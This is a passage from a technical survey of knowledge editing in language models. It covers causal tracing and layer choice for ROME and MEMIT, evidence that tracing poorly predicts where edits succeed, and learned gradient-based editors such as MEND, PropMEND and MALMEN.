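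The weak effect of a single layer's share of the push is partly expected, because MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. A more serious problem is that the shares also point in the wrong direction. MEMIT computes the push for layer 8 of GPT-J and uses the same direction at layer 3, but the layers in between transform whatever layer 3 adds. Li and colleagues computed the push for each layer directly and found that MEMIT's shares resembled it less at lower layers.

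Their fix, called BLUE, edits only the first and last of the chosen layers and computes a separate push for each. They tested it with 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, it raised MEMIT's efficacy from 66% to nearly 100% and its specificity from 52% to 84%. In GPT-J, efficacy was already above 98%, but specificity rose from 64% to 75%. Because the batches were applied one after another, some of the gain may come from damage building up more slowly rather than from better individual edits.

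### Edits that spill over

OverEdit needs a different remedy, because the search for a target normally uses only the new fact. Baghel and colleagues added one neighbouring fact to the loss. While searching for a $\delta$ that makes the model answer "Honda" for the iPad, their method also adds the same $\delta$ to the hidden state for the iPhone 11 and penalises any drop in the probability of "Apple" there. This prepares for the worst case, in which the neighbour's key is so close to the edited one that the edit adds all of $\delta$ to the neighbour's hidden state too.

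With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the extra term raised specificity on the stricter measure from 52% to 86%, while generalisation fell from 38% to 36%. On GPT-J, specificity rose from 63% to 81% and generalisation fell from 79% to 75%. The overall score improved by six points in both models.

The method requires at least one known neighbour for each edit. CounterFact supplies these, but Baghel and colleagues could not run the test on zsRE because it lacked suitable data, and a developer correcting real facts would have to find neighbours another way. The method also failed in one of the five settings the researchers tried. With PMET on Llama-2-7B, specificity dropped from 70% to 26%, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

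## How is the place to edit chosen, what does it cost, and does it matter?

ROME edits layer 18 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, and MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of the 28 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues chose these layers using causal tracing, which obscures the subject of a fact in the input and then tests which hidden states restore the right answer. Developers do this once per model, so it adds little compute to a large editing job. But tracing poorly predicts which layer suits a particular fact, and trying a few layers on sample edits seems to work at least as well.

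### Causal tracing step by step

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves every hidden state and notes the probability of the right answer, $P[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*[o]$.
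3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the subject again but replaces one hidden state, at token $i$ and layer $l$, with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture, which gives the probability $P_{*,\,h_i^l}[o]$.

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect of a hidden state is how much of it that one state brings back:

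$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h_i^l) = P_{*,\,h_i^l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map for one prompt, and averaging these maps over many facts shows the overall pattern in the model.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The last token of the prompt stood out on the map in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The last token of the subject's name stood out in the middle layers. Restoring its hidden state at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

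The next experiment restored only the MLP or only the attention contributions, ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's contribution made almost no difference. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6.

A further test restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so these early states seem to matter mainly through their influence on later MLPs. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values did not weaken the restoration in this way. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

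Some facts differ from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows".

### From a map to a layer number

The map shows an effect at every layer, and researchers have used several rules to choose which layers to edit. For ROME, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect. For MEMIT, they compared the effect of each hidden state with and without working MLPs, and picked the layers where the gap was largest. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a newer editor, uses the block of consecutive layers with the largest total indirect effect over 100 CounterFact prompts.

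*Circuit-Diff* (2026) checks the choice of layers by making real edits. It uses MEMIT's rule to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and runs MEMIT on the same 1,000 CounterFact records at each of eight candidate blocks of layers.

### The cost before the first edit

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J with 10 noise samples each. If a prompt has 10 tokens, the map has $10 \times 28 = 280$ cells, and ten noise samples make 2,800 restored runs per fact. For all the facts together that is

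$$501 \times 2{,}800 \approx 1.4 \text{ million runs}$$

The clean and corrupted runs add only about 5,500 runs. Separate maps for the MLPs and for attention each take as many runs as the first map, so all three maps take about 4.2 million.

A full map requires processing only about 14 million tokens, because the prompts are short. The runs need no gradients, and a graphics processor can handle many at once. Only the last subject token matters for choosing a layer, so a developer can trace that token alone. For 100 prompts in a 28-layer model, this would take 28,000 runs, a fiftieth of the number needed for the full map.

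For each model, both editors must also compute the covariance of ordinary keys once for every layer they edit. ROME used a sample of 100,000 keys. Meng and colleagues say MEMIT used 100,000 samples of Wikitext, which would take much more computation if each sample is a whole passage.

### The cost of each edit

The editing itself takes longer than one might expect from methods that solve an equation. Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 2022:

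| Editor | Work before the first edit | Time for 10,000 edits | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Tracing and key covariance | 12.29 hours | 4.4 seconds |
| MEMIT | Tracing and key covariance | 7.44 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | Choosing a layer and settings | 29 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| MEND | Training the editor | 98 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

MEMIT took 6.54 hours, most of its running time, to search by gradient descent for the hidden state required for each new fact. Computing and applying the weight changes took the other 0.90 hours. The searches are independent, so a better implementation could run many at once. ROME can't save time this way, because it applies edits one after another and each search has to run on the model that the previous edit produced.

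MEND does almost all of its computation during training, before any edit, and Meng and colleagues say this training takes hours to days. If it takes one day, MEND would have to make about 32,000 edits before its total time, including training, matched that of MEMIT's unoptimised code. MEND's speed didn't help in this test because its edits had little effect. After the 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 15.7% of cases, compared with 15.2% before any edit.

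### Why one trace serves every fact

If different facts sit in different layers, it would seem natural to trace each fact before editing it. A full map would take 2,800 runs per fact, while ROME's search for a value takes at most 20 steps on about 20 prompts. But tracing only the last subject token would take just 280 runs, so compute alone doesn't explain why facts aren't traced individually.

Choosing a separate layer for each fact would also make editing harder. MEMIT writes a whole batch of facts into the same layers with one joint change, which facts assigned to different layers could not share. The developer would need key statistics for every layer that any fact might use. Tracing also requires a right answer that the model already knows, so it can't choose a layer for an edit about a new company or a newly elected politician.

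The layer that tracing identifies for a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, a small change of wording moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but an editor that changes a single layer would have no good way to choose among the layers identified.

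### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Meng and colleagues thought the choice of where to edit mattered. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalisation highest at layer 18. For MEMIT, they tried five sets of layers in GPT-J. Four sets came from the region with large tracing effects, and they did considerably better than the fifth, a set of late layers with small effects.

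These comparisons average over facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, an edit should succeed more often at a layer where that fact's own tracing effect is large. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise. They then compared this score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer.

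The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effect well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

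| Factors in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. The table may exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from distinguishing the last layer from the other eight. Edits at those eight layers rarely failed, so tracing had little left to explain.

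But tracing predicted editing results hardly better where they varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editors (ROME, MEMIT and two versions of capped fine-tuning) on five tasks. Besides inserting a false fact, these included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in results on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the editor had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that was designed to imitate tracing and that nobody needs in practice.

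The negative result also held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, for GPT-2 XL, and for zsRE. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend to larger models or to knowledge that doesn't fit into short English prompts.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

A transformer's layers all add to the same hidden state, so an edit at one layer may be able to override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Holmov and colleagues later found that ROME and MEMIT override the old fact without deleting it. This fits the hypothesis well, since an editor that works this way doesn't need to find where the old fact is stored.

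Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, the exact layer where a single fact's trace peaks shouldn't matter much, and the low correlations are less surprising. But the conjecture doesn't explain why ROME's edits also succeeded in layers far from the middle.

Tracing is used to find where the model carries information about a fact during normal use, which may not be where a change would have the desired effect. Hase and colleagues therefore warn against treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Many interpretability studies had relied on such edits to check their findings.

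They do credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. So tracing was useful for designing the editors, even though it can't be used to choose which layer to edit for each fact.

### Models that are not ordinary transformers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) examines whether the same pattern appears in a different architecture. It studies Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention or MLP layers. Each block passes information between tokens through a running state, multiplies the result by a gate, and sends it through an output matrix.

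They traced 400 facts and corrupted each prompt by swapping the subject, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé, rather than adding random noise, which can put a model in states that normal text never produces. As in earlier traces, the effects were large at the last subject token in the early and middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers.

They then applied ROME to three matrices at every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. All three gave high scores over a wide range of early to middle layers, much as Hase and colleagues had found in GPT-J. But location still affected how well edits generalised. Edits to the gate and output matrices generalised worse after about layer 43, close to where hidden states at the last subject token stopped having much effect in the traces. Edits to the input matrix generalised badly in the early layers.

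Tracing gave less clear guidance on which matrix to edit. Editing the output matrix gave the best results, while edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers. The gate's effect was concentrated at the last subject token, as the MLPs' effect is in a transformer, which would have suggested editing the gate matrix instead. Sen Sharma and colleagues can explain the result from other parts of their traces, where the output had the stronger effect, but a developer would have had to choose which part to rely on before seeing how the edits performed.

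Masked diffusion models provide another test because they fill in hidden tokens in any order and let every token attend to the whole text. The last token of a name is therefore no longer the first position with access to the whole name. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, still found that tracing effects were strongest and MEMIT edits worked best at the last subject token and in the early to middle layers of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those from tracing, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring edits directly.

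### One fixed layer or the best layer for each fact

Each fact might still have its own best layer to edit, even if tracing can't find it. To see how much a perfect way of choosing the layer could gain, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited every fact at every layer with a variant of ROME and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

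Choosing the best layer for each fact gained almost nothing on the usual benchmarks. In GPT-2 XL, it scored 100% on CounterFact, compared with 98.7% for the best fixed layer, and the gap on zsRE was less than 0.1 points. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. Choosing the best layer for each fact raised the score there from 82.6% to 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.4% to 93.0% in Gemma-3-12B. Layers chosen by tracing scored 68.9% and 68.2%, respectively.

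Tracing did worse partly because Datta and colleagues picked their layers in this comparison after seeing the test results. They therefore also chose layers using separate data, and these were usually the best on the test set or close to it. Some of the gain from picking the best of dozens of attempts for each fact is also luck, so a method that had to choose in advance would probably gain less than the gaps suggest.

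Trying every layer is practical for a small model. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about 2 seconds on one GPU, so 100 sample edits at each of 48 layers would take 2.7 hours. The developer would also need key statistics for all 48 layers, but could collect them in one pass over the text. For larger models, Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis, which estimates the best fixed layer from the gradients for the old and new answers, without making any edits. They report that it chooses better layers than tracing does and takes less computation.

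### The best layer depends on the editor

If the location of a fact decided where to edit, different editors should prefer the same layer. They don't, as the settings in the ROME and MEMIT papers show:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | GPT-J (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer based on tracing | 18 | 5 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best layer in a search | 1 | 21 |
| Capped fine-tuning, best layer in a search | 0 | 0 |

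(Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, so their layer 5 is layer 6 in Hase and colleagues' numbering.) Each search used only 50 edits, but the differences are large. Plain fine-tuning did best near the bottom of one model and three quarters of the way up the other.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found yet another pattern with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights and keeps the original weights frozen. They taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of invented facts, placing the additions in an early, middle or late quarter of the model or in all its layers in separate runs. With the additions in early layers, the model correctly answered 32% of direct and reworded questions and 20% of questions that required applying a fact in a new way. With the additions in late layers, it correctly answered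 52% and 63%. Late layers also beat early ones on the application questions in all five models tested.

This looks like the opposite of ROME's use of early to middle layers, but the methods differ too much for the results to contradict each other directly. LoRA learns from several examples of each fact and can change attention as well as MLPs. Using all the layers worked best, at 90% and 82%, though the model then applied the facts more often to questions where they didn't belong. Developers can't assume that a layer that works for one editor will work for another.

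The best place to edit may also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in GPT-J and finds that formulas and verbal descriptions peak in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances of the same rule peak in layers 13 to 15. Its editor therefore changes two groups of layers. The evidence for this split comes from tracing, so it needs to be confirmed with edits before anyone relies on it.

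### Learning where to edit

Another option is to train a network to choose the location. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for models that recognise objects in images, in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*. To narrow the search, they first fine-tuned groups of three neighbouring layers in a 12-layer model on 100 volleyball photographs that the model had labelled as basketball. Changing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting predictions on similar images and leaving other predictions unchanged.

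Within those layers, a hypernetwork takes the image as input and produces a mask that selects which rows and columns of the weight matrices to change. Ordinary gradient descent then determines the size and direction of the change.

To meta-train the hypernetwork without a large collection of real mistakes, Yang and colleagues pasted a patch from one image onto another, which usually changed the model's prediction. They trained the hypernetwork to choose as few weights as possible such that fine-tuning those weights for a few steps would restore the prediction for the original image. When making an edit, a developer can raise a threshold to change fewer weights, which protects predictions on unrelated images but makes the correction less likely to carry over to similar ones. Yang and colleagues report the best trade-off of any method on their benchmark, though they tested only single edits.

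For models that handle both text and images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a learned editor that picks layers separately for each input. On the hardest test of generalisation, the editor scored 76.3% in Gemma 3, compared with 75.0% for layers chosen by tracing and 70.9% for always editing the last three layers. On the ordinary generalisation test, it scored about two points lower than both. Choosing layers for each input therefore brought little benefit over a sensible fixed choice.

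### What reliable localisation would require

A reliable method must select a layer before the edit, and edits there must work better than edits at a good fixed layer, on paraphrases and neighbouring facts as well as on the edited prompt. It should select the same layer when the fact is reworded. It must also be tested with the editor that will make the change, and take less compute than trying the candidate layers on a sample. On present evidence, causal tracing of individual facts does not meet the first two of these requirements.

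Even perfect localisation would help little on CounterFact or zsRE, where editing a fixed layer already scores within a point or two of the best possible result on the edited prompt. Biographical text leaves more room for improvement and is closer to what people might want to correct. For now, a developer would do better to start from the early to middle layers, test a few on edits like the ones they expect to make, and use the one that works best.

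### Finding the subject

ROME and MEMIT also need the subject's position in the prompt, because they take their keys from the subject's last token. CounterFact marks the subject in every record, but a user who reports a wrong answer won't mark it, and some questions have no obvious subject or have several. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts this dependence as a weakness of locate-then-edit methods in general. Its editor instead uses the hidden state and gradient at the position of the answer, which is included in every edit request.

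Knowing the position isn't always enough, because people refer to the same thing by different names. An edit stored under the key for "United Kingdom" will affect the answer to a question about "Britain" only if the two names produce similar keys. Hase and colleagues point out that CounterFact's paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject's name unchanged. High generalisation scores on that benchmark therefore don't show that an edit will work when the subject is called by another name.

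## How does a learned editor turn a gradient into an edit?

Learned editors such as MEND pass the fine-tuning gradient through a small network trained on example edits. They need thousands of examples, preferably with rewordings and unrelated prompts, but they don't need causal tracing, key statistics or the position of the subject. Two earlier methods also learned to edit from gradients, and both had problems with large models.

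### Training the model to be editable

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept gradient descent as the editor and changed the model instead. An edit takes a few gradient steps and stops as soon as the model gives the new answer. To prepare the model for this, they make a trial edit in every training step and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{base} + c_{edit}\,\mathcal{L}_{edit} + c_{loc}\,\mathcal{L}_{loc}$$

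$\mathcal{L}_{base}$ is the model's usual training loss. $\mathcal{L}_{edit}$ is positive if the trial edit fails, and $\mathcal{L}_{loc}$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit on other inputs. Because gradient steps are differentiable, training can backpropagate through the trial edit and adjust the starting weights so that the edit succeeds and changes other predictions less.

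In a small image classifier, each edit made with the best version of gradient descent changed the test error rate by 1.77 percentage points on average. Editable training reduced this to 0.86 points and left the error rate before any edit at 6.3%. In a German-to-English translation model, editable training more than halved the loss of translation quality per edit.

The choice of training edits also mattered. Sinitsin and colleagues corrected predictions for 1,000 photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The error rate shifted by an average of 0.31 points when training used random target labels, and by 0.15 points when the training targets were about as plausible to the model as the real corrections.

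The main drawback is that developers have to retrain or fine-tune the model itself, which made training about 2.5 times slower for the small classifier. Backpropagating through the edits and keeping a copy of the original model for comparison also take a lot of memory. Mitchell and colleagues could not run the method on models with billions of parameters on a single GPU. They also point out that the extra training may change the model's predictions before anyone edits it.

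### Masking the gradient

KnowledgeEditor, the early learned editor from De Cao and colleagues, avoids this last problem by training a separate network and leaving the model alone. An LSTM, a type of network that processes text one token at a time, encodes the question, the old answer and the new answer. Small networks then use this encoding to compute an update for each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(A \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + B)$$

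Here $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ is the fine-tuning gradient, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole update. The mask $A$ and the offset $B$ are both rank-one matrices, so the editor needs to produce only two vectors for each. Without the gradient, training on fact-checking took about ten times as long, and training on question answering never produced a usable editor.

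De Cao and colleagues trained the editor to make the new answer likely while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit, which they tightened during training. When they limited the size of the weight change instead, the edited fact-checking model kept only 45% of its other verdicts, compared with 98% under the KL limit, which suggests that a small change to the weights can change the outputs a lot.

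The editor worked best when its training included paraphrases. In the fact-checking model, 98.5% of edits then succeeded on the first attempt, and 98.6% of other verdicts stayed the same. The model also gave the new verdict for 95% of paraphrases, far more than after fine-tuning the first layer.

This editor had 54 million parameters, about half as many as the 110-million-parameter model it edited, and took about a day to train on four GPUs. The editor for question answering took three days. When Mitchell and colleagues tried KnowledgeEditor on four larger models, with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, its success rate was never above 4%. They suspect that a rank-one mask is too simple for longer target texts, and that it is harder to learn a weight change from the text of an edit than from its gradient.

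### Why the gradient is smaller than it looks

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses the gradient itself as the editor's input, which is difficult because the gradient is so large. A $d \times d$ weight matrix has a gradient with $d^2$ entries, or 100 million for $d = 10{,}000$. Even a single linear layer that mapped these entries to two vectors of length $d$ would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion.

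Fortunately, the gradient contains much less information than its size suggests. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the vector $u$ for one token and returns $z = Wu$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Changing the entry $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and does so in proportion to $u_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \delta u^T$$

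For example, if $\delta = (2, -1)$ and $u = (1, 0, 3)$, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&6\\-1&0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $u$, so the matrix has rank one, and the two vectors are enough to reconstruct it. Using the vectors barely reduces the editor's input for a matrix this small, but for $d = 10{,}000$ it reduces the input from $d^2 = 100$ million numbers to $2d = 20{,}000$.

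In the second matrix of an MLP, $u$ is the key and $\delta$ shows how a change in the value would affect the loss. A text with several tokens gives a sum of such products, one for each token. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately, into $\tilde{u}_i$ and $\tilde{\delta}_i$, and adds up the results:

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde{\delta}_i\,\tilde{u}_i^T$$

The complete edit can therefore have a rank of 10 or even 100, while a ROME edit always has rank one.

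By changing the two vectors, MEND can change how an edit affects other inputs. A plain gradient step for one token changes the output for any other input $u'$ by $-\alpha\,(u^Tu')\,\delta$, so the output shifts along $\delta$ for every input that overlaps with $u$. With MEND, the change is $-\alpha\,(\tilde{u}^Tu')\,\tilde{\delta}$. Training can move $\tilde{u}$ towards directions that the edited prompt shares with its rewordings but not with unrelated prompts. The vector $C^{-1}k$ has a similar role in ROME, but ROME computes it from statistics of ordinary text, while MEND has to learn its transformation from examples.

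### The editor network

MEND joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one vector $x$ of length $2d$ and passes it through two blocks:

$$h = x + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1x + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The products $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are low-rank matrices, which keeps the number of parameters proportional to $d$. The two halves of the output $g$ are $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$.

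Each block adds a correction to its input. $U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, so the corrections do too, and the network initially returns its input unchanged. The first edits in training are therefore ordinary gradient steps, apart from a rescaling of the vectors, and training only has to improve on them.

The inputs can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so MEND has to rescale them. It normalises each component of $u$ and $\delta$ to mean zero and variance one, using means and variances measured on the training edits.

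Matrices of the same shape share an editor network to save parameters. In GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues edited both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers. These six matrices have two shapes, so two networks were enough. Each layer has its own scales $s$, offsets $o$ and step size $\alpha$, which MEND learns along with the shared network weights.

Newer editors still use this design. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the same kind of blocks and adds a second network that selects which layers to change for each edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* adapts the network to recent models whose MLPs have a third matrix that acts as a gate, which it leaves unchanged.

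### One training step

Each training example contains an edit, a rewording with the same answer, and a randomly chosen unrelated prompt. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a training step goes like this:

1. Run the original model on "Who is the UK PM?" with the target "Boris Johnson", and compute $u$ and $\delta$ for each matrix to be edited.
2. Pass these vectors through the editor network and apply the resulting weight change.
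3. Run the edited model on "The prime minister of the UK is currently who?" and measure how improbable it finds "Boris Johnson".
4. Run both the original and the edited model on "What team does Messi play for?" and compare their predictions.
5. Adjust the editor network to reduce both losses, then discard the edited model.

Step 3 gives the editing loss and step 4 the locality loss:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde{W}}(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{loc} = D_{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

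Here $x'$ is the rewording, $y'$ its answer and $x_{loc}$ the unrelated prompt. MEND minimises $0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$. The editing loss $L_e$ uses the rewording because an editor trained only on the original prompt could succeed by memorising its wording, as fine-tuning often does. The language model's weights stay fixed during training, so MEND avoids the calculations that take the most compute in editable training.

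Every step starts from the same unedited model and draws its edit from a fixed dataset. Training therefore never includes gradients from a model that already contains earlier edits, and it covers only the kinds of edit in the dataset. The means and variances for normalising the inputs have the same limits. (RLEdit, a later editor, trains on sequences of edits instead.)

The training edits were also rather artificial. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues used zsRE questions with plausible alternative answers from another model, and reworded each question by translating it into another language and back. For GPT-style models, they used about 68,000 Wikipedia passages, and the target for each was a ten-token continuation written by a small language model. In place of a rewording, they used the same passage with up to half of it cut from the start, which is an easy test of generalisation.

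### MEND's original results

In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest models then publicly available. Their measure of edit success averages accuracy over the edited prompt and its rewordings, so it combines efficacy and generalisation.

| Edit success | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 80% | 58% | 87% |
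| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40% | 36% | 55% | 85% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| MEND | 81% | 88% | 88% | 89% |

The GPT models had to produce the ten-token continuations, and the T5 models had to answer zsRE questions. MEND had the highest success rate in every model, but it led fine-tuning by only two points in T5-XXL. It also did less damage to GPT-J, whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.031 after a MEND edit and by 0.125 after fine-tuning. Training the editor took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

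MEND's main advantage was that it worked at this scale. On the continuation task in distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, editable training succeeded on 93% of edits, compared with 86% for MEND, and raised perplexity less.

Mitchell and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the editor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of MEND | Continuations, distilGPT-2 | zsRE, BART-base |
|---|---|---|
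| Complete | 86% | over 99% |
| Separate editor for every matrix | 86% | over 99% |
| No input normalisation | 2% | 97% |
| Random start instead of identity | 27% | 94% |
| Transforms only $u$ | 63% | 98% |
| Transforms only $\delta$ | 80% | 99% |

Sharing editor networks barely reduced performance. Normalisation and identity initialisation were crucial for the continuation task but made little difference on zsRE, where nearly any version worked. Leaving out either also made training take about ten times as long. Editing attention matrices instead of MLPs lowered the success rate in GPT-J from 88% to 54%.

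### The editor learns what its losses measure

The locality loss uses random unrelated questions, which rarely resemble the edit, so it does little to protect neighbouring facts. Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra. The edited model still named the right makers of the Mustang and the Model S, but it now answered "Opel" for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. They suggest training on unrelated prompts that are more similar to the edit.

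The editing loss has a similar limitation. It rewards the new answer on rewordings, but not on questions about the consequences of the edit. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) kept MEND's network and replaced the rewordings in step 3 with such questions. For example, after learning that Keir Starmer is the UK's prime minister, the model should be able to give the prime minister's year of birth. *PropMEND* also computed the initial gradient from the whole statement of the fact, not just the answer.

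PropMEND was tested on statements that link invented people and companies to real things. For example, the model was given the statement that Adam Jacobson, an invented person, was born in the US, and was then asked for the currency of the country where he was born. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 8% of such questions correctly before the edit, 12% after an edit with standard MEND, and 64% after an edit with PropMEND. Putting the statement in the prompt instead gave 63%. The real-world entities and relations in these questions had also appeared in the editor's training.

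The new questions accounted for most of the improvement. In a version that edited fewer layers and scored 57%, going back to training on rewordings lowered accuracy to 11%. Moving that version's edits to the top layers, where MEND usually makes them, lowered accuracy to 41%. MEND's network seems able to produce much more useful edits than it learned to make in its original training.

### Combining thousands of edits

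When MEND receives several edits at once, it computes a weight change for each and adds them up. This works less well as the number of edits grows. MALMEN, the editor introduced in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023), keeps MEND's network but combines the changes differently.

The trouble with adding is that each change also affects the other edits' keys. Let $S_j$ be the weight change the editor computes for the key $u_j$. On its own, it would change the layer's output for that key by $d_j = S_ju_j$. After adding all the changes, the output for $u_j$ changes by

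$$\Big(\sum_i S_i\Big)u_j = d_j + \sum_{i \neq j} S_iu_j$$

and the extra terms can cancel what the edit was supposed to do.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One edit should raise the output for $u_1 = (1, 0)$ by 2, and another should lower the output for $u_2 = (1, 1)$ by 2. The weight change $S_1 = (2, 0)$ makes the first edit on its own, and $S_2 = (-1, -1)$ makes the second. Their sum, $(1, -1)$, raises the output for $u_1$ by only 1 and doesn't change the output for $u_2$.

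MALMEN looks for one change $S$ that has the intended effect on all the keys together. With the keys as columns of $U$ and the intended output changes as columns of $D$, the problem and its solution are

$$\min_S\ \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2, \qquad S^* = DU^T(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $S^* \approx (1.53, -3.21)$. The output for $u_1$ rises by 1.53 and the output for $u_2$ falls by 1.68, so both edits now mostly work. With $\lambda = 0$, both edits would be exact, but the weights would change more.

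This is nearly MEMIT's formula, with $\lambda I$ in place of the covariance of ordinary keys, so MALMEN's equation contains no information about which directions ordinary text uses. Protection for other facts has to come from the locality loss, which helps train both the editor network and $\lambda$. MALMEN also gets the intended output changes from a single pass through the editor, while MEMIT searches for each target by gradient descent.

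### Saving memory during training

Training MEND on thousands of edits at once takes a lot of memory. MEND computes the losses on the edited model and backpropagates through the language model and the editor network in a single pass, so it must store the editor's intermediate results for every token and every edited layer.

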